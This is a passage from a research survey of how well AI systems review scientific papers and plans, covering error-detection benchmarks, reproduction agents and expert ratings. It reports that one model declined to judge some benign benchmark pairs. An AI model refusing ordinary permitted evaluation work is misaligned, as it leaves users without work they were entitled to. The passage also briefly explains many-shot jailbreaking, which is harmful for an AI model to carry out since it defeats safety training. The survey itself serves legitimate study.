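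A flaw such as addressing the wrong problem is much harder to plant. The tester could add a line saying that most of the pupils with low scores miss a third of their lessons. A reviewer could then find the flaw by comparing that line with the plan's aim, so the test would become another consistency check. If the tester leaves the line out, the plan contains no sign of the problem, and a reviewer who misses it only lacks a fact about the schools.

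Planted-error tests need an answer key, and the easiest way to get one is to make the text contradict itself or its sources. Zubeldia and colleagues limited their audit to "objective, localisable" errors. They left out novelty, significance, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, since these usually have no clear right answer. A system could therefore find all 357 errors in the audit and still recommend an error-free but unimportant study.

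The choice of papers also limits what the tests can show. Most published papers, especially those a conference has singled out, were approved by people who thought the question was worth asking. A test of problem choice would have to use real plans that turned out to address the wrong problem, and show reviewers only what the planners could have known at the time. The testers would also have to establish that the problem was wrong and the project wasn't just unlucky, which is much harder than checking arithmetic.

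## Errors that AI systems find in real published papers

Researchers know where an error is if they planted it, but to establish what was already wrong with a paper, they mostly use one of two methods. Some collect papers that the authors later withdrew or corrected, and check whether an AI reviewer finds the error the authors admitted. Others run the reviewer on ordinary published papers and have experts check the errors it reports.

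Both methods are biased. Collections of withdrawn papers contain only errors that somebody noticed and the authors accepted, so they omit any flaw that a whole field has overlooked. As in tests with planted errors, an AI reviewer also gets no credit for finding a real error that isn't on the list. Experts who check the reviewer's complaints can give that credit, but they don't learn what it missed, and they see only the kinds of error that its instructions covered.

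### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SPOT. The errors in it come from withdrawals on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published work. A language model kept only comments that named a specific section, figure, equation or table, and dropped errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material. The researchers also removed older papers, along with errors that the papers' own authors had not acknowledged, leaving 91 errors in 83 papers.

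Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between text, tables and figures. Only two concern the setup of an experiment. A complaint that a study's whole design was mistaken would rarely have passed the filter, so SPOT can't measure how common such flaws are. Even so, 32 of the errors led to a retraction rather than a correction.

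In a 2025 test of ten models by Son and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1 percent of the recorded errors. Its precision, the share of its complaints that matched a recorded error, was 6.1 percent. Every other complaint was counted as false, though some could have been real errors that nobody had recorded. When experts checked some of the papers by hand, they found only one such error among the unmatched complaints, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

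One of those was a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because a gap in the core arguments for two theorems invalidated most of it. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged problems only in Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect.

Newer models do much better on at least some of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) ran tests on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single reading, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7 percent. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and gives each reviewing agent the full paper as context. In one case, Gemini on a single reading accepted a false claim about a class of functions, while the tool constructed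 a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with the original 21.1 percent, but warn that the two aren't directly comparable because their own grading accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The 21.1 percent also covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6 percent of the errors within four attempts, so some of the apparent progress comes from leaving out the images.

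The SPOT comparison also gives no precision for the newer systems. The best available evidence is from a survey of authors who tried an earlier version of the tool on papers they were about to submit to two conferences. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors responded. The feedback was mostly or entirely factual according to 56 percent of respondents at the theory conference and 65 percent at the machine-learning conference. In the machine-learning group, 35 percent said the tool had found a problem in their theory that took over an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have been more willing to respond.

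### A larger set of withdrawn papers

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started from 6,018 arXiv papers whose authors had withdrawn them for critical errors. Many withdrawal notes didn't specify the error, so the researchers kept only the papers whose notes did. They then excluded errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or a mistake in a paper that the work relied on. That left 1,225 papers, and they tested models on 245 of them, about half in mathematics.

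Each model could report up to five problems per paper. In 48.2 percent of the papers, o3's list included the error that the authors had admitted. The figure rose to 50.6 percent when o3 read the source files instead of the PDFs. Two language models, rather than experts, graded the answers, and a match counted only if both agreed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3's rate on the PDFs would have been 80.4 percent.

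Precision is even less certain, because there was no answer key for complaints about anything else in the paper. The two judges accepted 29.5 percent of o3's complaints and 35.2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. At that rate, an author who asked o3 for five problems would have to work through three or four false ones, and each might take an afternoon if it concerned a proof.

According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), both studies used prompts designed to extract errors and didn't test a complete reviewing system. As with planted errors, a model asked for an ordinary review might well have missed more. Both studies also chose papers in which the error was visible in the text, so their detection rates leave out many errors that no reader could have found.

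### How many mistakes published papers contain

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) started with 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. Another copy tried to remove the false positives. The researchers instructed both copies to ignore matters of judgement, including novelty and experimental design.

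The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99 percent of papers. The researchers checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. That is far above the figures for withdrawn papers, partly because any real mistake counted, not just the one that led to the withdrawal. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, the system found 60 percent of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain six or seven objective mistakes.

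Most of these errors do little harm. In one paper, for example, the text gives 500 steps for an optimisation procedure and a table gives 1,000. Bianchi and colleagues say that most of the mistakes leave a paper's main conclusions unchanged, but they don't count how many overturn one. They judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes "substantive", a category that includes anything that might confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One of these described a dataset as a hundred times its real size. Because the category is so broad, and all 60 papers came from the minority in which the system had already reported something substantive, the share of mistakes that change a main claim is probably well below a third.

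A few of these errors affect a paper's main results. One proof compares a deterministic controller with data in which actions were drawn uniformly from a continuous range. It divides the probability of an action under the controller by the action's probability density in the data. But the controller puts all its probability on a single action, and a uniform distribution over a continuous range gives any single action zero probability, so the ratio used in the proof doesn't exist. Three of the paper's four main theoretical results depend on this step. The error is local in the sense that it occurs in one place, and a reader who knows graduate-level probability can demonstrate it from a few lines of the paper.

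### The same people in training and test data

Bianchi and colleagues excluded experimental design, and with it many global flaws. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined one such flaw in a 2021 gesture-recognition study. The researchers wanted a rescue drone to recognize gestures from people on the ground. They filmed six participants making ten gestures, extracted their joint positions from each frame, and trained a program on 90 percent of the data. The program correctly classified about 99 percent of the rest.

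Varga argues that the designers probably pooled the frames from all six people and divided them at random. If so, the program was tested on people whose frames it had also trained on, and it could score well by learning how those six moved. The size of the test set supports this suspicion. If the participants contributed about equally, each supplied a sixth of the data, so a test set of one tenth was too small to hold all of one person's frames. Training and test accuracy also rose almost together, as one would expect from such a split.

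The paper assumes that its 99 percent accuracy on the test data predicts accuracy on the people a drone would meet on a rescue mission, most of whom it has never seen before. Without that assumption, the 99 percent figure is very weak evidence of how well the drone would do in a rescue, even if every number in the paper is correct.

Varga gave the paper to six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six concluded that the training and test data were not independent, a fault usually called leakage. Varga's prompt helped them a good deal by directing them to the evaluation procedure and asking whether the results were free from leakage. The test covered only one paper, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make the models suspect a sound study. The case does show that a model can recognise a familiar kind of global flaw from the published text when someone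 asks about it. Leakage is very familiar, and a survey that Varga cites found it in hundreds of studies.

### Rerunning the calculations

Some flaws show up only when somebody repeats the work. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to reproduce 111 published papers in computational physics. All of them used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent read each paper, planned its calculations, ran them for up to a few hours, and compared the results with the published ones. For about three quarters of the 571 numerical claims it tested, its result was within 5 percent of the published value.

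The agent raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, although its instructions never asked for criticism. By Huang's count, it found 85 of these only after running a calculation. In one paper, the energy gap between two electron states of a material was 571 units, but the agent calculated 429, a discrepancy that more careful reading would not have exposed. The agent's result for a related material agreed with the paper to within 2 percent, and experiments had put the disputed gap at 400 to 410.

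Huang concludes that criticism emerges from reproducing a paper and not from reading it, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 85 out of 88 objections suggests. An agent told to reproduce a paper has little reason to write down objections while reading, and human reviewers had presumably already caught much of what reading can catch, as Huang acknowledges. The count also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. When a language model sorted the objections again without seeing the original labels, it classified 71.6 percent as needing a calculation, because in many cases the agent's reading notes already contained the objection and the calculation only measured its size. The 88 objections are also the agent's own, which is a lower standard than errors that authors have admitted.

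Huang then had the agent study in depth a paper claiming that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would meet the industry's targets even with a gate (the part that switches the current) only 5 nanometres long. The calculations assumed no resistance where the metal contacts meet the material, an assumption the paper mentions in a single sentence. The agent calculated that the 5-nanometre device could tolerate a contact resistance of at most 31 ohm-micrometres, but the lowest anyone had achieved with such a thin material was 123. The agent concluded that the claim holds at 7 nanometres, is marginal at 6 and fails at 5.

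The journal's reviewers had raised 21 points about this paper, none of them about contact resistance. Any reviewer could have read the sentence that sets this resistance to zero, and an expert would hardly need a calculation to doubt that framing assumption. But showing that the headline result depended on it took a working simulation, which a person and the agent had spent about a week building.

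The order of the agent's work affected what it noticed. When it listed its concerns about the physics before using any tools, it came up with 14. When it read about the tools alongside the paper, it listed five, mostly things the tools could easily compute. This is only one comparison on one paper.

The agent also made its own mistake when it fitted a straight line through three points where the physics requires a curve, and misread the result. A human reviewer of Huang's paper caught this by reading.

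### What authors retract papers for

None of these studies measured what share of honest errors is local and what share is in the design. The closest figures are from medicine, where *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* sorted 884 retraction notices in clinical and translational research. Problems with generating or acquiring data accounted for 42 percent and problems with preparing or analysing it for 28 percent, with a small overlap. The remaining 294 notices, a third of the total, were for other reasons, such as the study's design or conduct, or were too vague to classify. Design faults therefore account for at most about a third of these retractions, and perhaps much less.

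Even this division doesn't match the one between local errors and global flaws. Some of the data problems were misidentified cell lines. The mistake may be a single mislabeled flask, but it can invalidate every experiment in the paper, and reviewers can't see it in the text.

Retraction notices are also a poor guide to causes. *Opening the black box of article retractions* surveyed researchers who had retracted papers for honest mistakes, and they gave reasons that were missing from the public notices. They most often blamed inattention, which suggests slips more than bad plans. But the survey focused on mistakes in managing data, so it was unlikely to find many design flaws.

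Honest errors account for a small share of retractions. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found that 15 percent of retractions in that field were for data errors without misconduct, while 75 percent involved misconduct. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* examined 2,906 research articles from 2010 to 2021 that a large database lists as retracted for error. In only 464 cases did the authors retract the paper themselves and cite honest error alone.

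Authors rarely retract a paper because it addressed the wrong problem, since its findings may still be reliable, with nothing to correct. Withdrawn papers therefore can't be used to measure how well AI reviewers notice a wrong problem choice, and neither can a check for objective mistakes. The closest case is a mathematician withdrawing a proof because somebody had already published the result. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) searched the withdrawal notes of about 2,600 mathematics papers for phrases to that effect and found 33 such papers. The search may have missed others whose notes used different wording or gave no reason. Even these cases are imperfect examples of a wrong problem choice, because often someone else had already solved the problem precisely because it was a good one.

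## AI reviewers tested on plans, premises and infeasible steps

A reviewer of a plan has to judge whether the planners could carry out the work and whether it would support the conclusion they hope to reach. She has no results to compare with the abstract and no calculations to rerun. Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI systems would notice flaws planted in plans, one using plans for machine-learning experiments and the other using applications for British research grants.

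### Two versions of one experiment

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of 1,858 pairs of proposals from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had singled out for talks or special mention. A language model wrote up an important experiment from a paper as a proposal, then planned one methodological flaw and edited it into a copy. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2 percent of the text, or roughly 20 words.

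The AI reviewer reads both versions, along with the research question and hypothesis, and picks the sounder design. It hardly has to search for the flaw, which must be in the few words that differ. The test therefore measures how well a reviewer judges a doubtful premise it has been shown, not whether it would have thought of the premise on its own.

One such pair concerns many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests until the model does the same. The attack works better with more examples. The planners want to know whether safety training changes how fast the attack improves as examples are added, or only how strong it is to begin with.

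Let *x* be the number of examples and *y* a measure of how unlikely the model is to give the harmful reply. The planners expect *y* = *a*·*xᵇ*, where *b* is negative, so *y* falls as examples are added. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *b*. If training only raises *a*, the attacker can compensate with a longer prompt, but if training brings *b* closer to zero, each additional example helps the attacker less.

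In the sound version, the planners test the model at several points during training and estimate *a* and *b* separately each time. In the flawed version, they analyse all the points together, with a separate *a* for each point but a single *b* for all of them, in order to make the estimate more precise. It does become more precise. But the experiment was supposed to find out whether *b* changes, and this analysis assumes that it doesn't. If *b* really went from −0.6 at one point to −0.2 at another, and the planners had used the same numbers of examples both times, they would get −0.4 for both. (The flawed version also compares the shared *b* with separate estimates, which could expose the problem if the planners took the comparison seriously.)

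The whole flaw is in one edited sentence, but a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting that sentence to the hypothesis. Ebadian and colleagues would presumably call it a circular evaluation. The table shows six of their other flaw types and how each could enter the charity's tutoring study.

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Example in the tutoring study |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the method being tested | Tutored pupils also get free breakfasts |
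| Blocked mechanism | The method has no chance to be useful | Only pupils with nearly full marks take part |
| Measurement mismatch | The measure does not fit the claim | The charity counts lessons attended and claims higher scores |
| Unfair comparison | One side has an advantage | Tutored pupils get extra time in the exam |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A theorem's conditions no longer hold | The analysis assumes independent pupils, but they share classes |
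| Data leakage | The method uses information it should not have | Tutors have seen the exam questions |

Confounded comparisons make up 20.5 percent of the pairs, unmet theoretical prerequisites 7.8 percent and data leakage 2.8 percent. Stronger models did better than weaker ones on every type of flaw, though the pattern is less clear among the leading models.

### Judging each pair twice

Each model judges a pair twice, once with the sound design first and once with it second, and gets credit only if it picks the sound design both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, declined to judge 7.8 percent of the pairs in at least one order. It scored 79.6 percent on the others, or 73.5 percent if refusals count as errors. (Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.)

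Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, scored only 43 percent, although about 66 percent of its individual choices were right. On 871 of the 1,858 pairs, it chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind the correct choice in each of these pairs. In 92 percent of them, that reasoning identified the planted flaw and why it mattered, so Opus 4.6 could evidently explain what was wrong with a design and still choose it when the order changed.

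When models got only one order right, it was often the one with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed version first may distort how a model then judges the sound one.

Opus 4.6 had also planned and written the flaws, so a model that can plant a flaw may not reliably reject it later.

Ebadian and colleagues filtered out the pairs that a group of models solved in both orders, which lowered these scores and may also have changed the mix of flaws. In Varga's test, all six models recognised data leakage when asked about it. If models usually find leakage that easy, the filter would have removed many leakage pairs, which might be why so few remain.

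### How often the planted flaw was real

Ebadian and colleagues used a language model to plant the errors, whereas SciReview used experts. They therefore recruited 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to check 210 pairs of original and flawed designs, with one person per pair. Each person first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the design clearly worse.

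They accepted 166 of the 210. The sample overrepresented pairs that leading models had failed. Correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of all the pairs are valid, plus or minus about five points. The rate was 66 percent for pairs that three leading models had all failed, compared with 93 percent for those that at least two had solved. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the answer key. The filter probably also raised the share of invalid pairs by removing easy ones.

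A reviewer who was right on every valid pair and guessed on the rest would score only about 90 percent, so 77.9 percent is somewhat better than it looks.

When the checkers rejected a pair, they most often agreed that the edit changed the method but thought the new method was a reasonable alternative, or that whether it did harm depended on details missing from the proposal. For example, the charity could test pupils right after the lessons or six months later. Both are sensible, and the better choice depends on whether the charity cares about lasting gains.

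The checkers' first choices suggest that these flaws are hard for people to spot too. They picked the original in 123 of the 210 pairs, picked the flawed design in 73 and were undecided in 14. Ebadian and colleagues warn against reading this as a human score, because the sample was unusually hard and this stage was mainly meant to make people study the designs. But in 46 of the 73 cases where a checker picked the flawed design, the checker then accepted the flaw as valid. These checkers had either missed a real flaw that they could recognise once shown it, or were deferring to the answer key.

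### Why models choose the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues read the model's reasoning behind its wrong choices and found that it often mentioned the problem. In one case, the flawed design used captions that revealed information the system under test was not supposed to have. The model's reasoning described this as a minor leak and favoured the design for disclosing it, which was "preferable to an unspecified procedure". Ebadian and colleagues call this mistaking specificity for rigour. A plan that describes a bad procedure exactly can look more careful than one that leaves a harmless detail unspecified.

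Another model favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. A standard method can be wrong for a particular question, even though its common use is some evidence that it works, since other researchers have presumably tried it. For example, most tutoring schemes may well teach pupils after school, but that doesn't help pupils who are absent.

Models also repeated the flawed proposal's own justification. The claim about precision in the jailbreaking pair is the kind of reason that could persuade them. It is true and sounds like something a careful statistician would say, but it has no bearing on whether the analysis can detect a change in *b*.

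Some models gave contradictory assessments. One flawed design left failed cases out of its win-rate calculation. A model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when the original design was shown first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study when the original was shown second.

In other cases, a model criticised both designs without seeing which criticism was decisive, applied a sound principle in the wrong place, or relied on a false memory of the original paper. Only the false memory is a failure of knowledge in the ordinary sense. The other two are mostly failures to weigh information the model already had, so giving it more facts might not help much.

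### Objecting unprompted and when asked

Every flawed proposal assumes something false, such as that *b* stays the same throughout training. Ebadian and colleagues compared how often models reject these premises when asked for an open-ended judgement and when told to look for a flaw. They used 896 pairs that at least one of three leading models had failed.

The ordinary prompt asks which of two designs is more methodologically sound. A second prompt says that one design contains a deliberately inserted flaw and asks which one. This raised the scores of both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A third prompt also names the type of flaw, which produced the largest additional gain for both models. So the models could have rejected many of the false premises they had accepted.

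Some of this improvement may be due to chance. Ebadian and colleagues chose the pairs partly because these two models had failed some of them, and a model that fails a pair once may pass on a second try without any hint.

The first hint works somewhat like a premortem, except that a team doing a premortem doesn't know that there is a fatal flaw, while the model is correctly told that there is one. Because the test had no sound pairs, the results can't show whether the hint would also produce more false complaints, as naming the kinds of error did in the Zubeldia audit.

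A fourth prompt supplies separate reviews of both designs, with the criticisms sorted by severity, without revealing that there was any tampering. This also helped, especially with Opus 4.7. The charity could do the same with its own plan by having several reviewers list their objections separately, then asking another to decide which matter most.

Every model with adjustable effort also scored higher when it used more computation, though the gains shrank at higher settings. Opus 5 on its lowest setting did at least as well as most of the other models on their highest.

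### One proposal at a time

Reviewers rarely see two versions of a plan that differ by one sentence, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal for soundness, from 0 to 100, without seeing the other version. Each model scored every version three times and got credit for a pair if the sound version had the higher average.

Opus 5 was again the best, but it ranked only 68.8 percent of 1,000 pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6 percent. All the models scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when they could compare the two versions directly. Detailed scoring guides written for individual pairs did not eliminate this difference.

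The models also solved rather different pairs in the two tests, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26. Skill at comparing designs is therefore a poor guide to which flaws a model will penalise when it sees a single plan. A real review is harder in one way, because the reviewer also has to decide whether the plan is good enough to go ahead. A model that gave every flawed version 85 and every sound one 86 would rank every pair correctly but could still approve the flawed plans.

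### Altered grant proposals

The second study comes closer to testing infeasible dependencies. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) used six computer-science proposals written for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. The researchers devised 42 ways to make a proposal worse and measured whether AI reviews criticized the damage or its direct consequences.

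Grant proposals are confidential, so the reviewing model had to run on a local machine without internet access. Thorne and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, in three arrangements. In the first, it read the whole proposal in a single pass. In the second, it reviewed related sections together, such as the budget, team and facilities. In the third, a "council", the model played five reviewers, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, ranked their reviews and then combined them as a chair.

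The three arrangements together detected 21.2 percent of the alterations. The table shows the percentage of reviews that clearly identified each kind of alteration, excluding partial matches, calculated from Thorne and colleagues' counts.

| What the researchers altered | Single pass | Section groups | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funder's call | 35 | 53 | 32 |
| Funding | 26 | 36 | 25 |
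| Timeline | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| Impact | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| Team's competence | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Clarity | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Reading in groups worked best for every kind of alteration and gave the most consistent scores when the same proposal was scored again. The council used several times as much computation as the single pass and did no better. Its five personas all ran on the same model, so they may have missed the same flaws.

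In *PaperAudit-Bench*, by contrast, models that read one section at a time missed more errors unless they also had a summary of the whole paper. The two results are compatible because Thorne and colleagues kept together the sections that a reviewer needs to compare. A small model may also have more trouble than a large one with a full proposal and its guidelines, which often took up about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words).

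The low rates for clarity partly reflect what Thorne and colleagues counted as damage. They deleted explanations of acronyms and connecting phrases such as "to bridge the gap", and no system ever flagged either change. A language model can usually work out what an acronym means, so the text may have been just as clear to it without the explanation. But the human reviewers they consulted beforehand had complained about unexplained acronyms, so the model was a poor substitute for the proposal's human readers.

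### Steps that nobody can carry out

Three kinds of alteration affect whether a team can do what it proposes. One kind, changes to the timeline, extended a project beyond the limit in the call, gave tasks too little time, or put milestones in an illogical order. The section-group reviewer noticed 27 percent of these changes. A reviewer can find a milestone that comes before the work it depends on just by comparing two rows of a timetable, as with the charity's late exam results. The project's length is even easier to check, because the call states the limit.

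Some changes to the budget also made the work infeasible. In one illustration, a staff member's share of working time falls from 40 percent to 1 percent, or about 24 minutes in a 40-hour week, while every cost stays the same. The totals are still correct, so a reviewer who only adds up the columns would approve the budget. The 36 percent detection rate also covers other funding changes, such as a higher contribution from the university, that were easier to defend or had more to do with the funder's rules.

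Changes to the team were much harder to notice. Thorne and colleagues removed or replaced important staff, or deleted the evidence that somebody had a necessary skill. A project has an infeasible dependency if it relies on training very large models and nobody on the team has done that. The flaw is also an omission, since the remaining sentences about the team can all be true. To notice it, the reviewer has to check who would do each planned task. The section-group reviewer caught 11 percent of these changes, and the other two caught 7 percent.

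GPT-OSS-20B was far from the strongest model available in 2026, and a leading model might find many more of these flaws. In the Zubeldia audit, the small models did far worse than the leading ones. Because the study tested only GPT-OSS-20B, on six proposals from one university, it is better evidence of which flaws are relatively hard to notice than of how often AI reviewers in general would miss them.

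### A tendency to check compliance

Thorne and colleagues also compared the content of the AI reviews with that of expert reviews. For two of the proposals, which had four expert reviews each, they split the expert and AI reviews into 500 separate claims, which experienced reviewers then assessed. Most of the AI claims were valid and they rarely contradicted the experts, but they were concentrated on requirements that a reviewer can check off a list.

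The difference was greatest on ethics. The model's reviews included specific concerns about data governance, data-protection law and environmental sustainability, while the experts usually just said the arrangements were adequate. Thorne and colleagues think such points are mostly too minor for a funding panel, which must judge whether the project as a whole deserves public money.

Nearly half of the section-group reviewer's claims were negative, compared with 17 percent of the experts' claims. It also scored proposals about 1.2 points lower than the other two arrangements on a scale from 1 to 6. Its higher detection rate may come partly from this harshness, since a reviewer that objects more often is likely to catch more planted flaws. The assessors tended to agree less with the model's criticisms than with its praise.

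To protect confidentiality, the assessors saw only one section of a proposal at a time, so they could judge whether a complaint about the budget was reasonable, but not whether the budget, team and timetable fitted together. Several global flaws in a plan show up only when those parts are compared.

### What the plan's text leaves out

The alterations that the AI reviewers noticed most often concerned the fit between a proposal and the funder's call. This is weak evidence that they can recognise a wrong problem choice, because the reviewer was given a document stating the purpose that the proposal failed to serve. Thorne and colleagues had changed the calls rather than the proposals, for instance by adding a theme that every project had to address. Thorne and colleagues also suspect that the model knew from its training what such calls normally contain, which would have made the changes stand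 out.

Tutoring fits the charity's aim of raising exam scores, and neither document would mention the absent pupils. If a funder had instead asked the charity for ways to reduce absence, even a weak reviewer might notice that tutoring didn't fit.

*Tampered ML* excludes this kind of flaw by design. Both proposals in a pair address the same research question, so models never have to judge the question itself. When models score a single proposal, the instructions tell them to ignore its novelty, its significance and whether the computing it needs is feasible. Ebadian and colleagues also kept only flaws that a reader can detect from the proposal and its research context. Their test could include the charity's unfair comparison, by pairing a plan that assigns places by lottery with one that compares attenders with non-attenders, but it couldn't include the flaw involving the absent pupils.

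An AI reviewer could spot the conflict over the late exam results from the plan alone, as it could a misplaced milestone, only if the planners wrote down both dates. Otherwise it would need internet access to look up the missing date. The search would take seconds, but Claude Code's failure to open the cited papers in the Zubeldia audit gives reason to doubt that a reviewer would do it.

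## How experts rate the reviews that AI systems write

Thorne and colleagues found that AI reviews of grant proposals paid attention to compliance, which fits a common complaint that AI reviewers give surface feedback and miss fundamental flaws. An expert can check whether the feedback is superficial by reading it, but checking whether it misses fundamental flaws requires knowing which flaws the reviewed work contains.

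### Rating criticisms one at a time

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

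The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, with the publisher's sites blocked. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine.

A scientist who knew the paper's subfield first judged whether each criticism was correct. She then rated the significance of each correct criticism as 0 (better left out), 1 (marginal, such as a typo) or 2 (acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper). For criticisms that scored at least 1, she also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

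| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | Met all three standards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Worst human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the best human reviewer 48.2 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two AI reviewers did about as well as the best human, and all three AI reviewers clearly beat the worst human. They made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important. Reviewers who give only surface feedback would probably show the opposite pattern.

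The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, because they had to choose their most important points, while a human could add many small corrections that lowered her average. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 made 259 (counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it). So an author would get about twice as many valuable criticisms from the best human, along with more minor ones.

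The scientists also agreed least about significance. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86 percent of the time and about its significance 60 percent of the time. They could probably tell which reviews came from AI systems, because those reviews followed a fixed format of claims and quotations. When Kim and colleagues asked for an overall verdict on each paper, the scientists said that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the best human in 48.6 percent of cases, which is impressive but less so than the ratings of single criticisms suggest.

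### Objections that experts dismissed

The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 complaints about AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a subfield's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN, the physicists' laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

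The expert was probably right that this objection was useless to the authors. But a reviewer who accepts whatever her field considers normal will also accept the false framing assumptions its members share. Some of the objections that experts dismissed as naive might expose such an assumption, though we can't tell how many from these ratings.

Another 46 comments said that the AI reviewers were too harsh, often inflating minor issues or demanding work beyond the paper's scope. In 37 more, the AI reviewer had said that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation and several lines of text correcting for it. Kim and colleagues say this happens because an agent reading long material summarises it when it runs out of room, and loses details.

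Mistakes like this matter particularly for global flaws, because many of these flaws are omissions. To know that a paper never corrects for a bias, a reviewer has to read the whole paper and its supplements closely, and overlooking one passage can make her wrong.

Experts praised the AI reviewers' scrutiny of statistics and methods in 45 comments, and praised them for reading the code in 28. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's main formula with the program behind it and showed that readers couldn't tell which of two calculations the researchers had run. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes too long.

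### How far reviewers repeat each other

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare different reviewers' criticisms of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if both reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. When both reviewers were AIs, 21 percent of pairs matched, compared with 3 percent when both were human.

Some of this gap comes from the length of the lists. If two reviewers make the same *n* criticisms, *n* of the *n*² possible pairs match, a share of 1/*n*. Identical lists would therefore give about 24 percent for the AI reviewers, which averaged 4.2 criticisms, and about 11 percent for the humans, who averaged 8.8. These are rough ceilings, since one criticism can match several others, but list length probably accounts for a factor of about two out of the sevenfold difference. The AI reviewers still repeated each other far more than people did, so when one of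 them misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too.

AI reviewers repeated *human* reviewers' criticisms much less often. One AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of a given human's criticisms, nearly the same share as a second human did (about 26 percent). Three AI reviewers together raised 46 percent. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82 percent of those were correct.

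### Flaws that nobody raised

Ratings of the criticisms that reviewers made show very little about the ones they missed. Suppose three reviewers of the charity's plan point out the wrong total, the misreported study and the unfair comparison. All three criticisms could get excellent ratings, and those ratings would be the same whether or not the low-scoring pupils were absent from school.

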